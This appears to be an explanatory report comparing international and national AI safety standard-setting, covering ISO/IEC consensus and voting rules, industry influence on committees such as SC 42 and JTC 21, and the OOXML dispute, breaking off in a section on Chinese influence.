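# Globally trusted AI safety standards: international and national standard-setting compared

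## What is an AI safety standard, and who can set one?

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to test, manage, secure or report on artificial intelligence systems. Engineers have used standards for more than a century, for things like screw threads and electrical plugs, and AI standards work in much the same way. A group agrees on a text and publishes it, and others choose whether to follow it. Some of these groups are agencies of one government, others are committees of delegates from dozens of countries, and AI companies have recently begun to form their own.

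Many people think that standards from multinational committees earn more trust around the world than standards written by a single country. This is plausible, but testing it requires first defining what counts as a standard, who writes it and what it means to trust it.

The usual definition of a standard comes from a vocabulary guide shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's *Consumers and Standards* gives this definition as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on substantial issues, but it does not require unanimity.

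Trade law uses a looser definition. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* still requires a recognised body's approval, but it also covers documents adopted without consensus and specifies that compliance is voluntary. This definition is more useful for comparing standard-setters because it includes texts that a single agency drafts alone. A standard, then, is a document of agreed requirements, methods or guidance for repeated use, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

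A regulation, which the WTO calls a "technical regulation", is mandatory, unlike a standard. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act binds developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the Act is being implemented. A principle is less specific than a standard. "AI should be secure" is a principle, and it is so general that no company could clearly fail it. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same distinction between the principles that governments discuss at the OECD and the G7 and the standards that turn them into instructions an engineer can act on.

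Company policies are the easiest to confuse with standards, partly because companies and politicians use the word "standard" loosely. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 six American technology companies promised the White House they would have "minimum internal standards" for safety controls in place by the end of January. An internal standard like this is a policy, because the company that wrote it can change it without asking anyone.

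### Four kinds of standard

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, sorts standards by purpose. One category, interface standards, covers the rules that let machines connect. It matters less here because one company's AI model can work well without fitting another's. Roberts and Ziosi make this point in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study that draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, and contrast AI with railway track, where two gauges make a route useless. With some regrouping, the brief's other categories form four kinds.

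Terminology standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI, and other standards use its definitions. Management system standards describe how an organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for risk, how staff assess it and how they correct mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the example for AI, and an auditor can certify a company against it without establishing how dangerous any particular model is.

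A test method standard specifies how to measure something. In April 2026 an international committee considered a Singaporean proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it would cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures. The aim is for two laboratories testing the same model to get comparable results.

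A method produces a number, but somebody has to decide which numbers are acceptable. Performance and risk thresholds set those limits, and they are the part of a standard that most obviously depends on values. American anti-discrimination practice, for example, uses the four-fifths rule, under which possible discrimination is worth investigating if a protected group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most favoured group's. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following a fairness standard built on that rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities in frontier models raise the same difficulty, so the 2024 policy brief suggests leaving them to groups of like-minded countries.

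### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way to give a standard legal effect is to cite it in law, and ISO describes three ways to do so. A legislature can name a specific edition, so the requirement stays the same until the legislature amends the law. It can name the latest edition, so a standards committee can change what the law requires. Or it can refer to an official list and presume that anyone who meets a listed standard has complied with the law. The European Union's AI Act takes this third approach.

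A country can also make another organization's standard binding. Since March 2026, Australia has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet security requirements drawn from a standard by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, as IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes.

Other routes don't require legislation. A government can write a standard into its purchasing terms, and a large customer can write one into its contracts. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that contracts will promote certification as much in AI as they have elsewhere. In some industries a few dominant buyers can make every supplier seek certification, but AI companies sell to so many sectors that few buyers have that leverage. Their interviewees also worried that models change so often that a certificate might lose its value soon after a company receives it.

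A voluntary standard can become hard to ignore if insurers and courts use it. Insurers can require compliance before they offer cover, or charge more without it. In a negligence case, a court may look to a published standard as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done, although following the standard does not guarantee a successful defence.

### Who writes standards, and who votes

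Since the claim about trust is a claim about membership, it makes sense to sort the setters by who belongs to them.

| Setter | Who belongs | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Officials of one state | The agency, often after public comment | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| National standards body | Companies, officials, academics and consumer groups of one country | Members of its committees | BSI in Britain |
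| Regional body | National standards bodies; in ETSI, also companies and agencies | National bodies, for full European Standards | ETSI's EN 304 223, on securing AI systems |
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | National bodies, with one vote each | SC 42, their joint AI subcommittee |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies as non-state members | Governments, in formal votes | Standards for AI in telecoms networks |
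| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individuals and companies | Those who join the ballot | IEEE 7003, on bias |
| Industry consortium | Companies and others that join | Members, under the group's own charter | MLCommons, which publishes safety benchmarks |
| Treaty organisation | States | Representatives of states | The International Civil Aviation Organization |

The rows overlap. The ITU is a treaty organisation, but it has a separate row because it also works as a technical standards body. ISO is non-governmental, but it notes that many of its members are part of their country's government or hold a government mandate, while others grew out of private industry associations. A vote at ISO may therefore express a ministry's position or an industry's, depending on the country. NIST contrasts the American system, in which private organisations lead and federal agencies are one participant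 among many, with the larger role of government in China and the EU. In November 2026 a Chinese regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The count is the regulator's own, but it shows how active one government can be in international standards bodies.

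Open membership does not guarantee diverse membership. Under the WTO definition, a body is international if the relevant organisations of at least all WTO members may join, regardless of which ones do. Engineers anywhere can join IEEE, but the 2024 policy brief does not classify it as truly international because so many of its participants are based in the United States.

A single-jurisdiction standard is written under the authority of one country, but not necessarily by its officials. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by early 2027. They are modeling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors, without government oversight. Because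 all three companies are American, foreign governments would probably see the body as American for now, whatever its legal form.

### What "globally trusted" could mean

The 2024 policy brief proposes three criteria for judging a standard-setting process: responsiveness, expertise and legitimacy. It says legitimacy requires people to trust the standard, so a broad range of stakeholders must take part. Broad participation is a reasonable goal, but this argument assumes an answer to whether multinational standards are more trusted than national ones. If trust simply means broad participation, multinational standards are more trusted by definition.

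It seems better to ask what would convince a sceptical outsider. The outsider would need to believe that the setter is competent, meaning that its experts understand the technology and the test measures what it should. The outsider would also need to believe that the setter is impartial. NIST calls this neutrality, and says users should see that a standard favours no particular nation or technical solution.

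The outsider also needs confidence that somebody checks compliance. This checking is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection, audit and certification. It can lag well behind the standard. When ETSI published its baseline security requirements for AI systems, the companion document on conformity assessment was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

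Diverse membership most obviously affects impartiality, but it could also raise or lower competence. The policy brief rates a globally inclusive arrangement high on legitimacy but low on expertise, and gives a small group of allied governments the opposite ratings. These ratings are judgements with no measurement behind them, but they suggest that gaining one kind of trust might mean losing some of another.

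It also matters who trusts a standard. Governments show trust when they cite a standard in law or accept a certificate from abroad. Companies' trust is harder to judge, since a company may adopt a standard it thinks poor because a customer insists, or ignore one it respects. Roberts and Ziosi found something like the second case. Their interviewees said the big international bodies had a strong reputation with governments and industry, but that uptake of their AI standards was low. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who adopts which standards. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, argued that shared standards could also build trust between competing AI labs and so weaken the incentive to race.

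Few members of the public ever read a standard, and most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall. So the public can mostly trust or distrust only the institution whose name is on the document.

### One requirement, from principle to audit

The principle that developers should test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it is hard to object to, but countries can disagree about whether to make that testing mandatory.

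The United States does not require AI models to pass a safety test before they are sold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary framework and expressly rules out a licensing scheme, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Developers who take part give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before outside organisations, called "trusted partners", receive them. Another country could endorse the same safety principle and make passing a test a condition of sale.

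Testers also have to choose whether to leave on a commercial model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testing such a model shows what it could do for someone who stole it or defeated its safeguards, while testing with the safeguards on shows what it could do for an ordinary customer. The same model might seem dangerous in the first test and fairly safe in the second, so two countries could both test honestly and still publish opposite conclusions.

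The threshold is even harder to share because the American one is secret. Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that scores above a classified line becomes a "covered frontier model". There is a decent reason for this, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, because a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. But Hickok argues that the secrecy undermines trust at home and abroad. Even the voluntary framework around the benchmark, which the White House finalised in August, was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

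A separate complaint is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. Most foreign governments would accept that the NSA has the necessary skill, but they would question its impartiality and object to decisions they cannot check.

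The audit comes last. The six companies that made promises to the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum internal standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each auditor may end up checking a company against standards the company wrote for itself. For the government's cyber tests, FAS instead proposes assessment by federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers they would judge. That deals with one conflict of interest, but it would probably do less to reassure the Chinese or Indian government, since the centres work under contract to the US Department of Defense.

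## How does a multinational standards body reach agreement?

At ISO and IEC, a group of experts drafts a text, countries comment on it until most of them can accept it, and then the countries vote. The joint *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out this procedure. The current edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026, replaced the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology (ISO, 2026). SC 42, which writes the AI standards, is a subcommittee of JTC 1, so it now follows the same procedure as ISO and IEC committees in other fields.

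Each country's national body chooses how involved to be in a committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observer (O-member) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 P-members and 25 observers in SC 42. If a P-member misses an important ballot, the central office sends a reminder and downgrades it to observer unless it replies satisfactorily within four weeks. A country can stay out of a committee and still vote on the last two drafts of the committee's standards.

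| Stage | Who writes | Who comments or votes | What the text needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New work proposal | Usually a national body | P-members vote | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus offers of experts | 12 weeks, or 8 |
| Working draft | A working group of experts | The same experts | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | The working group | P-members and observers comment | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks |
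| Enquiry draft | The working group and secretariat | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | The secretariat and its editors | All national bodies vote | The same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office | Nobody | Correction of errors only | Up to 6 weeks |

A project has 36 months from its acceptance to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses that deadline, the central office cancels it. The voting and comment periods add up to only 38 weeks at their default lengths, and most of the remaining time goes to drafting and arguing.

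### Drafting the text

Singapore's proposed standard on testing generative AI is one project that goes through these stages. The SC 42 meeting that considered it in April 2026 drew more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to IDM. A project like this can start only if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it. A "no" counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat, the national body that handles the committee's administration, may not judge whether the reason is good. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries voting "yes" must also commit experts, which stops countries from voting for work they expect others to do.

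The experts then form a working group or join an existing one. National bodies appoint most of them, but they act in a personal capacity and don't officially represent their countries. The committee appoints a convenor to run the group for up to three years, with no limit on reappointment. The convenor must set aside any national position. Each project also has a leader and sometimes an editor, who updates the text on the group's instructions. Countries don't vote at this stage, so people who attend with well-drafted text can shape a standard long before their governments or industries take a formal position on it.

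That formal position comes from a national mirror committee, the domestic group that follows an international committee's work. When the enquiry draft arrives, national bodies show it to as many interested people as they can, and ISO describes the resulting comments as the basis of the national vote. An expert may therefore help write a clause that their own country later opposes. Mirror committees also hide some disagreement, because a country where everybody likes the draft and a country where a large minority dislikes it may both vote "yes", although ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain if it has no consensus at home.

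Countries are supposed to settle their technical differences at the committee draft stage. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks of the deadline and proposes the next step, and the committee has to respond to every comment. Usually the working group goes through them one at a time, accepting, rejecting or rewording. If the secretariat wants to move on without a meeting and two P-members disagree, the committee must hold one. A draft can go through several rounds of comments. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that efforts to include more people had slowed this process, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly would reopen points the group had nearly agreed on.

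Under the new rules, a chair can skip the committee draft without a committee decision. The chair isn't supposed to do this if it would compromise consensus or quality. Skipping the draft would save months on an uncontroversial text, but on a contested one it would remove the main opportunity for countries to negotiate before they vote.

### Who decides that there is consensus?

ISO and IEC consensus requires no sustained opposition from important interests, and the committee must try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

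The committee chair judges whether a draft meets this definition, in consultation with the secretariat's committee manager. The chair has no vote and may not serve as a national delegate. When a delegation declares sustained opposition, the chair first decides whether the opposition qualifies. The objectors must have stated their view at a meeting with minutes and maintained it, and the view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. They must also represent an important part of the concerned interests, and the chair decides case by case which interests those are.

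This last judgement can be hard. Suppose two of 45 delegations object to a clause that requires developers to let testers examine models with their safeguards removed. If most of the companies that build such models are in those two countries, one chair could reasonably call the two delegations an important part of the concerned interests despite their small number, and another could reasonably disagree.

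If the opposition does qualify as sustained, the chair has to try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the chair can record the objection and carry on, for instance because satisfying one delegation would lose the agreement of several others. If it is still unclear whether a revised draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough to send it forward. Consensus therefore depends partly on the chair's judgment until the formal ballots begin, when the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies and only the votes count.

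### A worked ballot

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

Imagine that the countries vote like this on an AI testing standard, and that every "no" comes with technical comments:

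| | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Other national bodies | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For the two-thirds test, 20 of the 27 P-members whose votes count voted yes. That is 74%, so the draft passes this test. For the one-quarter test, 9 of the 33 total votes are negative. That is 27%, so the draft fails, even though 24 countries voted for it and only 9 voted against.

Removing one negative vote would save the draft. If one of the nine opponents had sent no technical comments, its vote would not count, leaving 8 negative votes out of 32, which is exactly a quarter and therefore allowed. The same would happen if one opponent abstained. Winning over the abstainers is much less efficient, since all three would have to vote yes to bring the negative share down to a quarter, or 9 out of 36. A committee that wants to save its draft will therefore look for the opponent whose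 complaint is easiest to fix and change the text to suit.

The two-thirds test prevents countries that stayed out of the work from imposing a standard on the P-members, while the one-quarter test lets those countries help block one. If only P-members voted, the two-thirds test would be redundant, because the one-quarter test would already require 75% support. The two-thirds test matters when many outside countries vote yes. If P-members split 18 to 12 and another 20 countries all vote in favour, only 12 of the 50 votes (24%) are negative, but the draft fails because only 60% of P-members support it.

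A country may not make its "yes" conditional on changes. If it insists on an amendment, it has to vote no and explain why. When a draft fails, the chair can revise it and hold another eight-week vote, or send it back for more comments. The committee can also cancel the project. The remaining option is to turn the text into a Technical Specification, a less settled kind of document for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification needs only the two-thirds majority of P-members, so the 20 votes out of 27 in the example would be enough to publish one if those members voted yes again in the new ballot.

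Countries sometimes change their votes after a ballot fails. In September 2007, a proposed standard for office document formats, ISO/IEC DIS 29500, failed its ballot in JTC 1 under the same two tests. The committee held a meeting to work through the comments and gave countries 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, 75% of the P-members voting then supported the standard and 14% of all votes were negative, so it passed.

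If an enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the countries vote again on a final draft, and nobody can make further technical changes at that stage. The committee keeps any late comments for the next revision.

### Adopting a text from elsewhere

DIS 29500 went through a fast-track procedure for documents that somebody else had already written. The new rules replace that procedure with an "adoption process". A P-member, the committee's secretariat or certain outside organisations can propose an existing document from any source, if its original publisher agrees. Two-thirds of the P-members voting in a four-week ballot must support the proposal. If the chair then agrees to proceed, the document goes to the enquiry vote without a working group or committee draft.

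Countries can still comment, but they mostly have to accept or reject the text as written. If the comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document enters the ordinary process only if its proposer allowed for that. A consortium or a single country's agency could in principle write a text alone and have it become an international standard, with other countries voting on it but not helping to draft it. Roberts and Ziosi worried that the earlier shortcuts risked corporate capture because they involved less scrutiny, and the new process probably carries some of the same risk.

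### Outsiders and appeals

Organisations that are not national bodies can take part as liaisons. A category A liaison works with the whole committee. It can propose new projects and nominate experts, who may serve as convenors. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to follow the work, while a category C liaison contributes to a single working group. Liaisons cannot vote, but committees must treat their comments the same way as comments from countries. To become a liaison, an organisation must be non-profit and win the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting. The central office also consults the national body of the country where the organisation has its headquarters.

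Roberts and Ziosi say two AI groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have this status. They thought the links with government AI safety institutes looked weak. That's a significant gap if the institutes are the ones working out how to test the most capable models.

A P-member can appeal within eight weeks if it thinks a committee has broken the rules or that a decision harms international trade, safety, health or the environment. For SC 42, the appeal goes first to JTC 1, then to the boards that manage technical work, and then to the governing board, whose decision is final. Appeals about drafts have to raise a question of principle or show that the contents could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the standard continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote. Individual experts, companies and charities have no right of appeal under these rules, so they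 would have to persuade a national body to take up their case.

### How ITU, IEEE and the IETF differ

Governments have final authority over standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Companies can join its standards work and contribute drafts, and many uncontroversial technical texts are approved after a comment period, without a formal vote. If a text has policy or regulatory implications, the ITU consults its member states. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to consider the text for approval, and it then passes only if no member state at the deciding meeting opposes it. A single government can therefore block such a text, which it could not do at ISO or IEC.

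At IEEE, the engineers' association, individuals vote on some projects and organisations, such as companies and universities, vote on others, but countries have no vote. At least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The worked example would narrowly fail here too if its 33 votes came from engineers instead of countries, because 24 out of 33 is just under 73%.

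The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules of the internet, has no formal membership and tries to avoid voting. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The group's chairs look for "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal. They are supposed to focus on whether the group has properly answered an objection more than on how many people raised it. One person who found a serious flaw that nobody could answer should be able to stop a design, even though nine people who merely disliked it might not. A steering group then reviews the text before publication.

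The IETF's looser process has worked very well for the internet. Roberts and Ziosi say that ISO also tried to write internet standards but had little success, because support went to newer bodies like the IETF. They doubt that AI would follow the same path. Companies had to agree on internet protocols for their networks to connect, whereas an AI company can sell a model without agreeing with anyone about safety. Similarly, Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm said on a panel in February 2026 that telecoms companies can't ship a product until it complies with a standard, but AI safety standards tend to come after the products (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026).

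### What the process does to a text

The ISO and IEC procedure is good at settling disagreements that people can express as technical comments. For example, two countries may define a failure differently or want different sample sizes for a test. Experts can compare the alternatives and pick one, or find wording that covers both. The obligation to answer every comment helps, since a small country with a good point gets a response even if it has no allies.

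The process handles disagreements about values badly. A country might object that a fairness test conflicts with its idea of equality, but its "no" vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. Participants therefore have an incentive to recast the dispute in technical-sounding terms or avoid it. Roberts and Ziosi cite ISO/IEC TR 24027, a document on bias in AI that treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. This makes the document easier for many countries to agree on, but leaves out much of what people argue about in debates over biased AI.

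A standards body can also reach agreement by writing options into the standard. ISO/IEC allow this for permanent differences, such as climate or mains voltage, and for "market differences", which they expect to fade. Options have to be few, clearly defined and equally valid. If no globally relevant solution is feasible, even with options, the project is not supposed to go ahead as an international standard.

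Under the rules, differences in legislation and social conditions count as market differences, which is a problem for AI. Some of these differences may fade, but there is little reason to expect countries to agree on discrimination or state secrecy. Allowing options in a test standard can also defeat its purpose. If some countries insist on testing a model with its safeguards on and others with them off, a committee could allow both. Two laboratories could then follow the same standard and report results that cannot be compared.

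Vaguer wording is often even easier to agree on. A committee that can't agree on how much risk is acceptable can require each company to set its own limit, write it down and review it regularly. An auditor can check that the company has done this, and almost no country has a reason to vote against it. But this postpones the question of what is "good enough". Rebecca Weiss, the head of MLCommons, told the same February panel that this question keeps coming up and needs a broad consensus.

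There is a reasonable case for writing standards this way. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, argued on the panel that standards about processes should remain useful as models improve, while specific evaluations will need updating. A detailed test could be obsolete before the final ballot closes. Still, many countries' support for a standard is weaker evidence than it looks if they all agreed because the text left the hardest decision to someone else.

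The new deadlines could add to the pressure. A long-time member of SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee, predicts in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* that the tighter timescales will affect the kind of standards committees produce. The post is explicitly a personal and somewhat cynical opinion, but the prediction is plausible, because when a project is close to cancellation, a committee may find it easier to delete a disputed requirement than to spend another year arguing about it.

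A committee can also settle for a document with less authority. ISO and IEC suggest publishing a Technical Specification when a committee can't resolve every technical issue in time, and different specifications may offer competing solutions. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting, but it can't contain requirements or recommendations. ISO and IEC's main documents on AI bias so far include the Technical Report that treats bias as inaccuracy and a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, on how to reduce bias.

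## Who has influence inside international standards bodies?

Every country in SC 42 has one vote, but it votes only after somebody has proposed the project, written the draft and answered the comments. The countries and companies that do this work have much more influence than countries that only vote.

SC 42's formal membership is broad and growing. It had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, and 49 and 26 by September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third of these 75 members are developing countries. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, cited that share as a sign of inclusiveness in a July 2025 discussion, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

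Participation is much more uneven. Just over 35 national bodies attended SC 42's April 2026 meeting, so around half of the members may have been absent. The business plan gives a total of more than 800 experts but no breakdown by country. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that countries in the Global North sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while those in the Global South often abstained. Abstentions don't count, so the countries that vote have more weight.

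### Who holds the posts?

The business plan also lists 19 leadership posts. These are the chair, the committee manager, and the convenors and secretaries of the working groups, some of which SC 42 shares with other committees.

| Region | Posts by national body | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Ireland 4, United Kingdom 2, France 1, Italy 1, Switzerland 1 | 9 |
| Asia-Pacific | Japan 3, Australia 1, China 1 | 5 |
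| North America | United States 4 | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | None | 0 |

The United States holds the two most senior posts in SC 42. Its national body, ANSI, runs the secretariat. JTC 1 appointed Wael William Diab, from the United States, as chair when it set up SC 42, and he is due to stay until the end of 2027, according to ISO. South Africa holds its post on behalf of a partner committee on language, so no African or Latin American country leads a group for SC 42 itself. Developing countries get some of the editing work. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 backed an Indian expert as editor of a project on removing identifying details from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

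A chair's or convenor's country can be a poor guide to who employs them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that SC 42's American chair was a vice-president in the research arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It also found that a Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The business plan lists that employee as a working group convenor from Ireland. Convenors are supposed to set aside their country's position, but their employer's interests may matter more.

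### Why domestic institutions matter

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, gives a reason to doubt that the United States will dominate international AI standards, even though it has most of the leading AI companies. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries about international product standards from ISO and IEC and international accounting standards from the International Accounting Standards Board. They asked how companies learned about proposals, how they tried to change them and whether they succeeded.

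Büthe and Mattli concluded that influence depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. ISO and IEC want one position from each country. Most European countries have a single national body at the top of an organised system, which can tell companies about a proposal early and combine their views into a national position. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write standards and often compete, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. American companies tended to hear about proposals later and had more trouble getting their views across, so Europeans had more influence over product standards.

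Accounting is a useful check on this argument because there it is the United States that has one dominant standard-setter, while Europe's arrangements were fragmented. American companies did better in accounting, which makes it less likely that European companies are simply better at lobbying. Still, the surveys relied on companies' own reports of their influence, and a company may not know why it won or lost an argument.

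Later evidence from AI supports the basic idea but complicates the comparison between America and Europe. The United States chairs SC 42 and runs its secretariat, so its fragmented domestic system hasn't kept it out of senior posts. More importantly, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large multinational technology companies placing experts in several national committees at once, each of which helps decide one country's vote. An American company can therefore benefit from the well-organised European systems that Büthe and Mattli thought gave its rivals an advantage.

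### How many of the experts work for companies?

The best evidence on employers comes from JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. It doesn't publish a list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who were involved. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
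| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not stated | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four representatives.

The count covers at most about 70% of the experts, since the European Commission told the investigators that more than 200 took part. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who lists their membership online. That seems a bit optimistic, because consultants, unlike most civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise this work.

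Official replies leave it unclear whether industry has a majority on JTC 21. The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for a list of participants. The European Commission initially accepted that industry was in the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But in a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave no response rate.

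Both counts could be right. If the questionnaire treated consultants as independents, companies would also be a minority in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, at 38%. The counts may disagree mostly about whom consultants represent, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that run JTC 21, focused mainly on transparency in their reply to the European Ombudsman. They pointed to a public website, a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and a public enquiry on each finished draft. They also cited their rule that working documents should not be shared with outsiders. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

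Industry also has a large presence on the national committees behind the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the places on the British, French and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The American committee for SC 42 included IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's membership page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

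Even these figures may understate the companies' influence, because many members do very little. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position, but can still choose when to speak and how hard to push. Another expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries supported the same view and all turned out to have the same line manager.

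It is harder to show that this changes the standards. One expert who sat on both committees said that industry lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. This is a single anonymous account, though it fits the vague wording of many AI standards. The Commission's defence of industry is reasonable up to a point, since companies have much of the expertise and will have to use the standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some of the most capable AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, partly because they had no tradition of working in these bodies.

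### The fight over Microsoft's document format

Companies also fight each other over standards. The best-known case at ISO is the 2007–08 dispute over DIS 29500, or Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind Microsoft's .docx files. OpenDocument, a rival format supported by IBM and Sun Microsystems, was already an international standard, and some governments had begun to favour it. Ecma International, an industry association, approved Microsoft's text of about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1's fast track. National bodies then had five months to vote.

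In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before its vote and swung the result in favour. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners offering marketing support if they took part. Microsoft said the email was a mistake and it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote, officially because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

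Similarly, several countries became P-members of the international committee shortly before the September 2007 ballot on OOXML, and most of them voted yes. This looked like vote-packing to OOXML's opponents, but joining late was within the rules, and IBM was lobbying hard against it.

The new members weren't enough to win that ballot. Only 17 of 32 P-members (53%) voted yes, and 18 of all 69 votes (26%) were negative. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about 1,000 proposed responses to countries' comments. They had no time to discuss most of the responses, which they settled in a single paper ballot. The standard then passed because established members, including Britain, Denmark and Norway, switched from no to yes.

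Norway's switch was especially controversial because its national body voted yes despite opposition from most of its committee. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned in protest. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the international result, but the ISO and IEC management boards rejected the appeals in August 2008, and the standard was published that November.

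This episode shows how easily a determined company can add votes at the national level, where a few dozen people may decide a country's position, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft bought the result. Many of the new members then stopped taking part, so the subcommittee on document formats had lasting trouble getting enough votes on its other business. The current rule that downgrades absent P-members would help with this, but it wouldn't stop a country from joining for one vote.

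### Does China control these bodies?

Concerns about Chinese influence stem partly from the senior posts Chinese nationals have held. Houlin Zhao led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and others were president of ISO from 2015 to 2017 and of IEC from 2020 to 2022. The Chinese government also treats international standards as a policy goal and encourages companies to propose them. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, which some developing countries adopt as policy.

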